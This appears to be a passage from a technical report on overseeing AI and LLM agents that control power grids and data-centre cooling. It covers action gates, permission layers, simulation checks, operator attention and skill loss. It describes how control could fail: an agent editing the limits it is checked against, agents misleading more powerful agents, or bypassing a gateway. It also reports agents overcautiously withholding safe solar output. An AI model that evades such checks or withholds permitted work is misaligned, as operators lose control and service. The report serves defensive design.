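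The engineer should try several values, because the network may respond differently to small and large changes. Some combinations would be unrealistic, such as very hot servers with no heat load, and the network's response to those is weak evidence of how it behaves in normal operation. If the controller is an LLM, each test needs many repeats. A positive result shows that the heat load influenced the decision, but other factors may have mattered too.

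Over a few months, the owner could count how often each type of claim turned out to be correct. The owner should also compare the agent's predictions with a trivial forecast, such as one that temperatures will stay the same, because an agent could otherwise earn a perfect score with safe predictions. The operator's screen should leave out claims that no measurement or rerun could contradict, such as a claim that a valve setting supports global decarbonisation.

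## Checks between a proposed action and the equipment

An operator who can't rely on a controller's explanations can still restrict what the controller does. An action gate is a check that a proposed command must pass before it reaches equipment. The check is based on the command's expected effect, so it works the same way whether a neural network, a team of LLM agents or a conventional optimiser proposed the command.

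### One command through the gate

Suppose identical lines join three buses in a triangle. Each line can carry 120 MW, and 150 MW flows from a power station at bus 1 to customers at bus 3. In a simplified calculation called DC power flow, the flow between buses $i$ and $j$ is

$$f_{ij} = \frac{\delta_i-\delta_j}{x},$$

where $\delta$ is the voltage angle at each bus and $x$ is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. The path through bus 2 consists of two lines and has twice the reactance, so it carries half as much as the direct line. The direct line carries 100 MW and the other path 50 MW.

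An agent now wants to take line 1–2 out of service for maintenance. A full gate has seven steps:

1. The agent fills in a fixed form with the action ("open") and the line ("1–2"). Software rejects free text, unknown names and impossible values.
2. Software checks whether this agent may open this line at this time.
3. A deterministic simulation calculates the flows with the line open. All 150 MW would take the direct line.
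4. Software compares the result with the limits. Because 150 MW is more than 120 MW, the gate refuses.
5. If the command had passed, a person would approve it where the rules require that.
6. The control system would then open the line, and the gate would mark the approval as used.
7. Finally, the gate would compare the measured flow on the direct line with the prediction, and call the operator if they disagreed.

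The example leaves out the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any one line. This grid breaks that rule from the start, because losing the direct line would put 150 MW on the path through bus 2. A real gate would also have to simulate the loss of each line.

Nowaczyk describes much the same order, with quick checks of format and preconditions before the simulation. If any check fails in that design, the system leaves the equipment alone, gives a short explanation and calls a person at once.

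Leaving the equipment alone is not enough for a plant that needs continuous control. A cooling plant can hold its last setpoint for a few minutes, but if the servers get busier, something has to lower the setpoint. The trim-and-respond rule could take over then. A mismatch at the last step is harder to handle because the command has already run. Closing the line again may be the right response, but that command also needs its own check.

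The gate also has to refuse an action when it can't complete its own checks. Mylonas and colleagues' control-room assistant for the Greek transmission grid never replaces a missing measurement with zero. If the power-flow calculation fails, the software reports that no result is available, because a report of zero violations would look like a safe result.

### Who may change what

The longest operating record for the permission step comes from Microsoft. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that governs more than 20 AI agents working on a cloud network across hundreds of data centres. Each request passes through five layers of permissions, which cover the platform, the service, the function, the values the agent enters and the circumstances. For example, a rule might let an agent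 query at most ten devices, and only during an active incident. Each agent acts on behalf of a particular person and can never do more than that person is allowed to do.

In eight months, Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorised changes. A check took 3.2 milliseconds on average. The checks wrongly blocked 0.3% of legitimate operations, which would be one or two a day at the reported 450 daily agent operations.

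This record is less impressive than it sounds, because the agents have no permission to change network devices or the core platform. An agent that finds a fault requests a playbook, a fixed procedure that engineers have written, tested and approved, and the playbook makes the change. The record shows that the permissions held, but not that the agents chose the right playbooks. An authorised playbook can still cause an outage if it runs at the wrong time.

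The agents regularly tried to use tools outside their permitted set because the LLM hallucinated abilities, which is a good reason to refuse any action that no rule allows. Two weaknesses remain. The person whose authority an agent acts under must be logged in, which is inconvenient when faults occur at night. The permissions also apply to each agent separately, so an agent that can only read data may still mislead one with wider powers.

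*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), a guide for large shared laboratories, advises treating an agent that controls instruments as a fallible operator, never as a safety controller. Limits on movement, speed and exposure should be built into the equipment's firmware or control system where possible, and existing machine protection and the operator's override should take precedence over the agent. A gateway between the agents and the control system can restrict each agent to a short list of readings and settings, whatever the agent's own code does. But a program that connects to the equipment by another route bypasses the gateway, so the owner has to close those routes or repeat the limits in the equipment.

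An agent must not be able to edit the limits either. If the agent in the three-bus example could raise the direct line's rating from 120 to 160 MW in a settings file, the gate would approve a flow of 150 MW and record no violation. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for agentic AI in energy systems, warns that this can happen whenever an agent can change the problem it is solving, because the check then uses the changed problem as its baseline. It therefore places the veto outside the agent. Changes by the configuration agent in the LLM-LC cooling design would need to pass a gate for the same reason.

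The Greek assistant keeps calculation and authority outside the LLM, which can only choose among nine tools and fill in their inputs. Mylonas and colleagues switched off one control at a time to see what each contributed. Without the format check, 18 of 36 malformed requests ran. Without the limit of five tool calls, one request led to 14 calls. However, the only actions that need approval are a simulation of line outages and two forecasts, so the approval step has not yet been used on an LLM's command to a circuit breaker.

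These controls also can't detect when the LLM has misunderstood a request. In 11 of 310 ordinary runs, it picked the wrong data source, date, hour or number of records, such as a generation forecast when the operator had asked about demand. In 3 of 60 approval tasks, it proposed simulating the loss of one line when the operator had asked for two. The LLM's mistaken requests were all valid and permitted. The screen shows the source and inputs behind each result, but an operator has to read them carefully to catch such mistakes.

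### Simulating the consequences

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, tested the simulation step on a model grid with 14 buses and 20 lines. An agent may ask to change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some demand or do nothing. The gate releases action $a$ in state $x$ only if

$$G(x,a)=\mathbf{1}[a\text{ is well formed}]\times\mathbf{1}[\hat f(x,a)\in S]=1.$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. A DC power-flow calculation predicts the state $\hat f$, and $S$ is the set of states in which the network stays connected and every line, generator and cut in supply is within its limit. If the gate blocks an action, it lists the limits the action would break and passes the case to an operator or a separately certified controller.

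The test used a random generator in place of an LLM. The generator was set to propose unsafe actions 84% of the time and produced 421 in 500 trials. A format check alone let all 421 through, while the power-flow gate released none and typically took 0.18 milliseconds per decision. But the test used the same model to label actions as unsafe and to choose which to block, so only a software bug could have made the gate fail. Rafy acknowledges this and treats a second experiment as the main evidence.

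In the second experiment, the gate's model no longer matched the grid. When the load at each bus differed from its measured value by up to 20%, the gate accepted 5.6% of unsafe actions. When the lines' real ratings were 20% lower than those in the model, it accepted 30.1%, and with a rating error of only 5% it accepted 10.2%. Load errors have less effect because they partly cancel out between buses, whereas the rating errors all overstate how much the lines can carry.

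Such errors are plausible, since a line can safely carry less power on a hot, still day. An owner could set lower line ratings in the gate, but it would then block some safe actions. DC power flow also leaves out voltage limits, and checking those requires a fuller calculation.

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for data-centre cooling that corrects commands as well as checking them. Several reinforcement-learning policies propose actions, and a digital twin simulates each one. Software moves any unsafe action to the nearest safe value, then selects the best candidate. An engineer can review the choice, change it or switch to a conservative policy. In case studies based on a real data centre's cooling system, the paper reports energy savings of up to 4.09% without breaches of the service limits.

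Correcting an unsafe action to the nearest safe one works well for a single setpoint. If a policy proposes 31 °C and the limit is 30 °C, 30 °C is a sensible replacement. Correction is risky when several settings depend on each other, because a pump speed chosen for 31 °C may be wrong for 30 °C. It makes little sense for switching, where the nearest safe alternative to opening one line might be opening a different line, so a gate should reject unsafe switching actions instead.

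The twin's accuracy determines how much margin a cooling gate needs. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) compared a twin of the Frontier plant with 47,186 records from 2023. The twin's typical error in the return temperature was 2.0% to 2.7%, depending on the loop, or about 0.7 to 0.9 °C at 35 °C. A gate would therefore need a margin of at least 1 °C, and more to cover unusually large errors. Most of the error was a steady offset that calibration could remove. However, the twin calculated these temperatures from an energy balance, and a gate also has to predict how they will change in the minutes after a new setpoint.

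Naug and colleagues plan to develop guardrails for their own Frontier policies in simulation, but they have not reported how well such guardrails work.

### When the agent and the gate share a mistake

A gate that simulates perfectly can still approve a dangerous command if it starts from the wrong data. In the three-bus example, suppose a communications fault has frozen the reading for the power sent from bus 1 to bus 3 at an old value of 100 MW. The agent proposes opening line 1–2 because it calculates that the direct line would then carry 100 MW, which is within the limit. The gate does the same calculation with the same reading and approves. The direct line then carries 150 MW, a quarter more than its rating. A second agent that checked the plan against the same data would also have agreed.

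Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, argues that a gate needs evidence that the agent's mistake can't have affected. In the example, this could be a separate meter on the direct line, which correctly reads 100 MW. The gate takes that measurement $y$, adds the change $\Delta\hat f$ that its model predicts, and tests whether

$$y+\Delta\hat f \le f_{\max}.$$

With the frozen reading, the model calculates that the switching would raise the flow on the direct line from 67 MW to 100 MW, an increase of 33 MW. Adding this increase to the meter's 100 MW gives 133 MW, which exceeds the 120 MW limit, so the gate blocks the switching.

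The test can still fail, because the predicted change also depends on the frozen reading. If that reading had been 60 MW, the predicted increase would have been only 20 MW, and the gate would have approved the total of exactly 120 MW. Xia therefore recommends calculating the change from inputs that the suspect data can't distort, such as the limits the operator has set for each generator. In this example, comparing the meter with the model would also reveal the fault, but real errors can be too small to detect this way because they are about the size of the meter's own error.

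Xia tested the idea on a simulated local network with 123 buses and 26 solar plants. Each request was to let some of the plants produce more power, which raises the voltage nearby. The voltage had to stay within 5% of normal. Xia kept a hidden "true" grid separate from the operator's model and introduced mistakes into the operator's records.

The ordinary gate simulated each request and checked for inconsistent measurements. The independent gate also read four smart meters where the model predicted the largest rise, and added the predicted rise to their readings. It then made a quarter or half of the requested change and compared the effect with the prediction. The table gives the share of unsafe requests that each gate approved.

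| Mistake in the operator's records | Ordinary gate | Independent gate |
|---|---|---|
| Solar plant recorded on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% |
| Line impedance recorded as too low | 24% | 10% |
| A plant's automatic voltage control is off but recorded as on | 12% | 3% |
| Voltage regulator's position reported wrongly | 14% | 1% |

Wrong phase records cause the most trouble. Local networks carry power on three separate conductors, called phases, and if a plant is recorded on the wrong one, the model predicts the voltage rise in the wrong place. When phases were recorded wrongly, the meter check alone reduced unsafe approvals from 42% to 28%, and the partial trial alone reduced them to 21%. The meters are independent of faults such as a frozen reading, but their phase labels come from the same records the model uses, so a labelling mistake can affect both and the meter check helped less than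 one might expect.

Independent evidence matters even more when someone deliberately tampers with the data. When the solar plants sent false data, the ordinary gate approved 95% of unsafe requests and the independent gate approved 3.1%.

The extra checks led the independent gate to reject 22% of safe requests when the data were correct, compared with 3% for the ordinary gate. Most owners would see fewer rejections, because Xia chose requests that brought the voltage within about 1% of its limit. On the same requests, adding a simple safety margin to the ordinary gate rejected about half of the safe ones at a margin of 0.5% and all of them at 1%. Reading the meters on demand also takes minutes, so Xia suggests reserving the full procedure for requests that the model places near a limit.

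Xia then had three Claude models decide on requests and let them read the meters. With no gate and no instruction to check the meters, they did so in 89% to 100% of cases. When a plant's phase was wrong, a script that relied on the model caused violations in 13 of 23 unsafe requests. Haiku 5.5 caused four, Sonnet 5.5 one and Opus 5.5 none. Applying the independent gate to the Claude models' decisions reduced their total from five to one.

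These numbers are too small to rank the models, but they suggest that a capable agent with independent data can do much of the gate's checking itself. When Xia offered the gate as an optional tool, Haiku used it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in 100%, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Almost all the remaining violations came from the gate's own mistakes. Xia still recommends enforcing the check from outside, because an agent that usually checks may sometimes fail to. That seems right for grid switching, where one skipped check could cause an outage.

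The same reasoning applies to agents that check one another. Grid-Agent's validator runs its power-flow calculation on a copy of the network model given to the planner, so it can catch a bad plan but not a wrong measurement in that model. Adding agents provides independent evidence only if at least one of them, or the gate, has a separate source of measurements.

### Combinations, delay and inaction

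Checking each command alone can miss a dangerous combination, like the three cooling changes that were each safe but together overheated the servers. If only 100 MW is flowing in the three-bus grid, opening either line 1–2 or the direct line is safe, but if two agents each open one, the customers at bus 3 are cut off. The gate can prevent this by handling one command at a time and updating its data before checking the next. TwinGridShield's tests covered only single actions.

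*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) addresses the related problem of agents taking steps in the wrong order or too often. Its examples include an approval used twice and two agents holding a lock that only one may hold. The proposed supervisor sits between an agent's reasoning and its actions and blocks any step that the workflow doesn't permit at that point. It can't check whether a permitted step has the right contents, so a grid would still need the simulation.

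Most software checks add little delay. In the Greek assistant, they account for less than 1% of the roughly two seconds a request takes. Human approval can take minutes, and the grid may change in the meantime. The assistant's approvals expire after five minutes by default, but they aren't tied to the state of the grid that the operator saw. This matters little for a forecast, but when an operator approves a switching command, the gate should repeat the simulation immediately, before the command is executed.

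A gate cannot catch harmful inaction because it only examines commands it receives. Suppose demand at bus 3 rises from 150 to 190 MW. The direct line would then carry about 127 MW, and someone would have to start a generator at bus 3 or disconnect some customers. If the agent has crashed or misread the situation, it sends no command and the gate has nothing to check. TwinGridShield tests the present state when an agent explicitly proposes doing nothing, but the agent must still send that proposal. Owners therefore need alarms and protection that monitor the equipment directly.

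A strict gate can also cause inaction by blocking a partial remedy. Suppose a line rated at 120 MW is carrying 150 MW, and the best available action would reduce this to 125 MW. TwinGridShield's rule would block the action because the line would still be overloaded. In an emergency, a gate should check whether the action improves matters without creating a worse problem elsewhere.

An agent can also be too cautious. In Xia's tests with correct data, the Claude models released only 68% to 76% of the solar power operators could safely have allowed, compared with 96% for the trusting script behind the independent gate. The gate can't recover the difference, because it never receives the requests the agent holds back. Here the caution wasted solar power, but similar caution during a shortage could leave customers without electricity.

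### Limits on autonomy in four engineering fields

Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed agents in power systems, vehicles and robots (including drones), high-performance computing and communication networks, and found that the most credible designs in all four fields limit what an agent can do on its own. Power-system agents give advice or leave the calculations to solvers, while robots have safety filters between the planner and the motors. Communication networks need checks between a plain-language request and a configuration change. Agents that repair faults in high-performance computers need supervision before they act alone. The time available for recovery ranges from milliseconds for a motor to hours for a computing job.

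Al-Refai and colleagues call this agreement the strongest cross-domain evidence in their survey and conclude that unrestricted autonomy is not currently viable in any critical infrastructure. The conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence is mainly about what designers chose. The survey doesn't compare restricted and unrestricted agents on the same plant, and designers may agree partly because they follow the same safety standards or are similarly cautious.

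They also warn that designers of robots and vehicles may rely on a low-level safety filter without measuring how much risk gets past it. Rafy and Xia's mismatch tests measure this for grids, and a buyer could ask any vendor of an action gate for similar tests.

They recommend deciding before deployment when an agent may advise, recommend or act. For robots and vehicles, they add that an agent should lose its authority as soon as conditions leave the range in which engineers have validated it. Some designs already do this by switching to a simpler, verified controller. A cooling plant could return to trim-and-respond control when the heat load or the wet-bulb temperature leaves the tested range. A grid has automatic controls for frequency, but no equally simple controller can decide which lines to switch after an unfamiliar failure, so operators have to take back that decision.

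## Keeping operators able to correct the system and run it without AI

An operator who has to take over a switching decision from an AI after an unfamiliar failure needs recent practice and current knowledge of the grid's state. When an AI handles the routine work well, operators lose much of that practice and knowledge. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem decades before anyone proposed LLM agents for control rooms.

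### The ironies of automation

Engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) pointed out that the remaining tasks include dealing with faults nobody anticipated, so the operator has to handle the hardest cases with less practice.

An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Skills and knowledge of how the plant behaves both fade without use, so someone who has spent years watching an automatic controller may be inexperienced again. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations of operators wouldn't have. Early trials of agentic controllers could likewise look safer than they are, because their first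 supervisors will have learned the job without such controllers.

Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who gets control back without warning has had no such preparation.

Even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens, so close watching by operators is not a solution. Alarms have to monitor the controller, and someone has to notice when the alarms fail. FirstEnergy's operators did not notice in 2003. A controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pump slowly loses power, a cooling agent may keep opening the valve, and the temperature will look normal until the valve can open no further. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. The graceful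 degradation that NIST asks for is compatible with this only if the controller reports how much it is compensating.

Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for an operator to check the decisions of a controller that the owner installed because it decides better than the operator does.

### Measured effects on people

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice without checking it enough. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. Skill loss is a decline in what people can do without the software. Researchers can detect automation bias in an afternoon experiment, but skill loss takes months to develop and is harder to measure.

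Evidence from control rooms is limited. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support in Control Rooms*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) asked people to handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had an AI that diagnosed the fault and recommended a control setting. That group reacted faster and found the work less demanding, but it scored lower on overall performance and on situational awareness, meaning how well people understand what the plant is doing and what it will do next. The final consequences for the plant were about the same in both groups. Eye tracking showed that people with the AI looked more at its suggestion than at the written procedure.

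These results need to be replicated. The abstract reports that awareness rose, which contradicts the paper's own comparison, and the two groups add up to 48 people although the paper reports 47. The researchers also treated the AI's recommended settings as ideal, so the experiment can't show what people do when the advice is wrong.

A larger experiment on the same simulated plant also tested simpler aids. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and gave them faults such as a failed pressure controller that they had to replace by hand. Software that prioritised alarms, with no AI advice, reduced errors in the hardest of the three scenarios, which involved a flood of alarms, but made no clear difference to errors in the other two. The improvement was one of about 30 comparisons between the two groups,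 so it could be chance, but it's a good reason to compare an AI adviser with better alarms as well as with no help.

Students have few long-practised skills to lose, so neither experiment measures skill loss. Medicine has better data on skill loss. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload might explain part of the drop.

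Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of wrong advice in medicine by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, so expertise helped, but not nearly enough.

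Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If control rooms are similar, operators need to practise diagnosing faults more than operating valves by hand.

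### One grid operator and a machine-learning adviser

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government lab, has developed a way to study how grid operators use machine-learning advice. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) combined four kinds of evidence in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*. A chest sensor recorded variation in the time between heartbeats, which falls as mental effort rises. Software logged how long the operator took, how much they changed the grid and which violations remained. After each trial, the operator answered questions about trust and workload and then gave an interview.

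The pilot had one participant, who worked in a replica control room on a simulated grid with 118 buses. The participant dealt with seven possible equipment failures, each with and without a neural network called ACAT that recommended remedies. The participant took longer with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios, but neither ACAT nor scenario difficulty had a statistically significant effect on time.

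The participant said interpreting ACAT's advice took longer than solving the problem without it. ACAT identified equipment by bus number, while operators think in substation names. It also too readily recommended cutting customers' supply, a last resort the participant never needed. After five of the seven scenarios, average trust in ACAT was around 2 on a five-point scale, compared with at least 3 for the written procedures.

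Low trust made sense when the advice was poor, but it persisted when the advice seemed to help. When a transformer failed, the participant took nearly twice as long with ACAT and trusted it less than the procedures, yet solved the problem with about half as much intervention in the grid. The participant had already seen that scenario without ACAT, so practice may explain the better solution. If ACAT was responsible, the case shows what researchers call disuse, the rejection of advice that would have helped, which is the opposite of automation bias.

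The pilot had only one participant, so it can't show how operators in general would respond. But it quickly revealed faults that the developers had missed, such as the problem with the bus numbers, and a utility could use the same method to look for faults before buying an AI adviser.

### The attention budget

Suppose an agentic controller makes 60 proposals an hour and an operator needs two minutes to check each one. The review time is

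$$T = N\,q\,m,$$

where $N$ is the number of proposals, $q$ is the share that go to the operator and $m$ is the time per check. Reviewing everything takes 120 minutes in every hour, or the full attention of two people. If the software escalates only a quarter of the proposals, the operator checks 15 and needs 30 minutes. An operator who can spare just 20 minutes can check no more than a sixth of them.

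These averages understate the review load in the worst hours. If a storm causes the agent to make 40 low-confidence proposals in an hour, reviewing them takes 80 minutes at a time when the operator is already busy.

Escalation also misses some errors. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, ten of them harmful, and escalates 250, including seven of the harmful ones. If the operator catches five of those seven, two harmful proposals go ahead with a person's approval and three go ahead without review. Even a perfect reviewer could stop only seven. To stop more, the agent must be able to tell when it is likely to be wrong, and it can't tell that from a frozen meter's reading.

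The two approved errors are understandable, because the operator sees about 35 sound proposals for every harmful one, and approving everything would be right 97% of the time. At 15 checks an hour, a harmful proposal appears about once every two hours and 20 minutes, and the operator may have stopped looking closely by then. False proposals planted to keep reviewers alert are better kept for a simulator, because Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate makes operators distrust it.

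Checking a random sample of the proposals that were not escalated would show what the agent misses. About 45 proposals an hour are not escalated, so a 5% sample adds about two checks an hour. With three harmful proposals among 750, finding one this way would take more than 100 hours on average. Sampling can reveal a weakness over several weeks but offers little protection during any one shift.

The French grid operator RTE and its partners built an attention budget into a competition for AI grid controllers. In Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), *Learning to run a power network with trust*, each alarm to a simulated operator used up one unit of attention. The budget $\alpha$ recovered whenever the controller stayed silent:

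$$\alpha_{t+1} = \begin{cases}\alpha_t - 1 & \text{after an alarm}\\ \min(3,\ \alpha_t+\mu) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The recovery rate $\mu$ added up to 1.5 units a day, far less than 15 checks an hour, but each alarm was meant to start a proper study of the grid. An alarm counted as useful if it came 10 to 60 minutes before a blackout.

The two best controllers each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios. The first gave a useful warning in five of its eight failures, and the second in four of its eight. In one scenario, the second controller sent its last alarm more than an hour before the blackout and had no budget left for another.

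Another test supports Bainbridge's argument. Marot and colleagues gave the same simple alarm rule to a passive controller, which did nothing, and an active one, which tried to solve problems. Both eventually failed in all 24 scenarios, but the rule gave useful warnings in 14 of the passive controller's failures and only 10 of the active one's. An improved rule raised these numbers to 21 and 13. The active controller solved the easy problems, so its remaining failures had more complicated causes and were harder to predict.

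No real operators took part, and the researchers chose the budget themselves. Before a utility sets a limit on escalations per hour, it should measure how long its own staff take to do a check and how much spare time they have on a bad day.

### Options, goals and limits

An operator who gets one recommendation can only accept or reject it. GridOptions, a tool that supports staff in a transmission operator's control room, presents several options with evidence for and against each. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in such a control room. The paper argues that this approach uses operators' expertise and makes them less likely to rely on AI too much or too little.

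Suppose a power line is close to overloading. The software might suggest switching another line to reroute power, reducing a wind farm's output, or starting a gas plant. Switching is fast and cheap but might leave the grid vulnerable to another failure. Cutting wind power wastes clean energy, and the gas plant is expensive and may need hours to start. An operator who knows that a repair crew is working near one of the lines can rule out switching, even if the AI ranked it first.

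The display should also show how long the operator has to choose an action. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, call this limit the last time to decide, which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a power line will trip in 15 minutes and a remedy takes five to work, the operator has ten minutes to choose it. A gas plant that needs more than 15 minutes to start is no longer an option.

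Comparing options takes longer than approving one. If each comparison takes four minutes instead of two, 15 escalations fill an hour, so offering several options suits a few important decisions better than frequent small ones. GridOptions is deployed with real operators, but that alone doesn't show that they make better choices or keep their skills.

For frequent decisions, operators can set the goals and limits and leave the individual actions to the controller. Mussi and colleagues describe a version that railway operators are exploring, in which the AI reschedules trains on its own and supervisors adjust train priorities or the length of delay that triggers a change. In a cooling plant, a shift engineer who expects a heatwave could lower the maximum coolant setpoint for the afternoon.

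The best evidence from real plants for this approach comes from Luo and colleagues' cooling trials, in which facility managers wrote the limits, though not always consistently. But setting a limit once a week gives operators little practice in running the plant, so this design does more to help them correct the controller than to help them take over from it.

### Learning in both directions

European researchers are working with operators of power grids, railways and air traffic on what they call co-learning, in which people and AI systems learn from each other. For grids, an AI assistant recommends ways to relieve congestion and learns from the operator's response. For railways, a dispatcher and an AI both suggest timetable changes and check each other's suggestions. An air-traffic version would help supervisors decide when to split or merge sections of airspace.

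Leyli-abadi and colleagues list four ways in which the software could help people learn. It can make its advice understandable, let people explore the problem, require them to contribute or reflect, and show them patterns in their own decisions. For example, the software might have an operator choose a remedy before it shows the AI's choice. If the two differ, the operator learns something about the grid or the AI, and the AI's developers get an independent judgement to learn from.

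RTE already had similar aims in 2020, when Marot, Rozier and colleagues named over-reliance and deskilling among the greatest dangers for control rooms in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*. They wanted operators to keep solving problems manually. An operator can take months to learn an unfamiliar grid. Picault and Goubet suggest that RTE's newer agents could help train newcomers when experts are too busy to mentor them, by proposing other approaches and explaining the simulation software.

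An assistant can also hinder operators' learning. Bainbridge noted that someone who follows instructions gets no practice at working out what to do, and wondered whether a very clear display might teach people less by sparing them the need to think. Asking operators for their own answer first addresses both concerns but takes time. Learning can also go wrong on the AI's side, because if operators approve its proposals out of habit, it will treat those approvals as evidence that it was right.

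Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that there are still few real-world examples of such systems. The clearest case of operators learning from an AI is still Google's staff learning from DeepMind's early cooling advice, but nobody reported testing whether they became better at running the plant without the AI.

### Four degrees of oversight

Different tasks need different amounts of human involvement. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, March 2026) sets out four oversight modes for AI in critical infrastructure. The last column gives examples.

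| Mode | What the person does | Proposed use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Takes no routine part | Actions too fast for people, with built-in safeguards | A data centre cuts its power use within 100 milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Supervises and can override | Steady operation and maintenance forecasts | An agent adjusts a coolant setpoint by tenths of a degree |
| Human in the loop | Must approve each action | Restoring service and other high-consequence decisions | An operator approves reconnecting a district |
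| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and rules for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery | Managers decide which customers to reconnect first |

Sharma and Pursiainen intend a system to switch between these modes or use several at once, which is more realistic than choosing one mode for a whole plant. They based the scheme on standards, law and earlier research, and did not test it with operators.

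The second mode relies most on the kind of monitoring Bainbridge considered impossible. That mode is reasonable for a slow cooling loop with good alarms, but not where safety depends on a person noticing a rare mistake on a quiet screen. The fourth mode is difficult because, as Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge, stress and too much information impair people's judgement in a crisis. Managers should therefore settle as many priorities as they can beforehand, such as the order in which hospitals and water pumps get power back.

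Switching modes can cause confusion. Bainbridge cited research showing that people need to know which tasks the computer is handling, since otherwise nobody may be responsible for some tasks. If an agent stops adjusting the cooling towers but continues to control the pumps, the screen has to show this clearly, and the operator has to confirm taking over the towers.

### Practising with the AI off

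Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or to give them simulator practice where that was impractical. In a cooling plant, manual control would use little extra energy. Half an hour in an eight-hour shift is about 6% of the time. If the AI saves 10% of the cooling energy and operators run the plant as efficiently as the old control rules did, the practice would reduce the saving by about 0.6 percentage points.

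On a power grid, mistakes during practice could cut off customers, so most drills belong in a simulator. Operators need a realistic simulator to practise fast, accurate reactions, but a simple one can teach them how the system basically behaves. No simulator can include faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge advised teaching operators general ways to investigate a problem as well as set responses, and giving them unfamiliar faults to solve.

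A good drill would remove everything that depends on the AI, including its summaries and generated displays, because an operator who has always read the AI's account of the plant may struggle to interpret raw measurements. Some drills should also leave the AI running but make its output wrong, because deciding to overrule an AI that sounds confident takes a different skill from the easy task of switching off one that has obviously crashed.

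A utility could score such drills with the measures Amazu and colleagues took from their simulator's ordinary logs: how soon people switched to manual control, when they reached the right setting and whether the plant stayed safe. It would not need to fit its staff with sensors, and it could repeat the drill every few months. If people with an AI take longer each time, their skills are probably declining.

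These experiments show that researchers can measure manual takeover, but they didn't test whether regular AI-off drills preserve skills. Bainbridge's advice rests on general evidence about practice and memory. A utility could test that advice by giving some crews monthly drills and others yearly ones, then comparing how they handle the same surprise fault. It could also use the result to decide how much practice to pay for. Bainbridge expected the most reliable systems to need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice during normal work.

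### Controllers that keep changing

An AI controller that learns from every shift is hard for operators to understand because its behavior keeps changing. An operator may know that the controller reacts slowly on humid afternoons and watch it more closely then. If an update fixes that problem but makes the controller give too little weight to pump wear, the operator will still be watching for slow reactions instead of pump wear.

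Refusing all updates would also be a mistake. DeepMind's cooling controller saved more energy over time, and equipment and weather change even if the software doesn't. A sensible compromise is to let the AI learn in the background but release changes on fixed dates, after testing them and telling the operators. An urgent safety fix could go in sooner, with a briefing at the start of the shift.

The update notice should describe how the controller's behaviour has changed, because "Updated to version 3.2" doesn't help operators. Before release, engineers could run the old and new versions on the past month's records. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 8,640 decisions in 30 days. If the versions disagree on 2% of them, engineers have about 170 cases to sort into a few patterns, such as "now lowers the coolant setpoint earlier when several jobs start together". Operators could then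 practise with examples of each pattern. Engineers would still need a simulation, because old records don't show how the plant would have responded to the new decisions.

A controller is harder to keep stable when it consists of several agents, because each agent may come from a different supplier with its own update schedule. The owner should release the agents together as one tested version. If a supplier hosts the language model and can change it without notice, the owner can't promise operators a stable controller.

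Operators' opinions may also change more slowly than the software. In the pilot by Wenskovitch and colleagues, the only participant's trust in ACAT moved quickly in the first few trials and then settled. This suggests that a poor first version could harm the reputation of a much better second one. More dangerously, operators might keep trusting a controller after an update has made it worse. Single-session experiments can't detect either effect. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) addresses how to design studies that follow people through repeated use, the kind that control rooms need.

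### When review becomes a formality

Some critics would say that, despite all this effort, human approval is only a formality. The operator has too little time, the AI is usually right and its explanations may mislead, so the operator approves nearly everything. The owner can then claim human oversight and blame the operator when something goes wrong. The mammography results support this objection, since even experts often accepted wrong advice.

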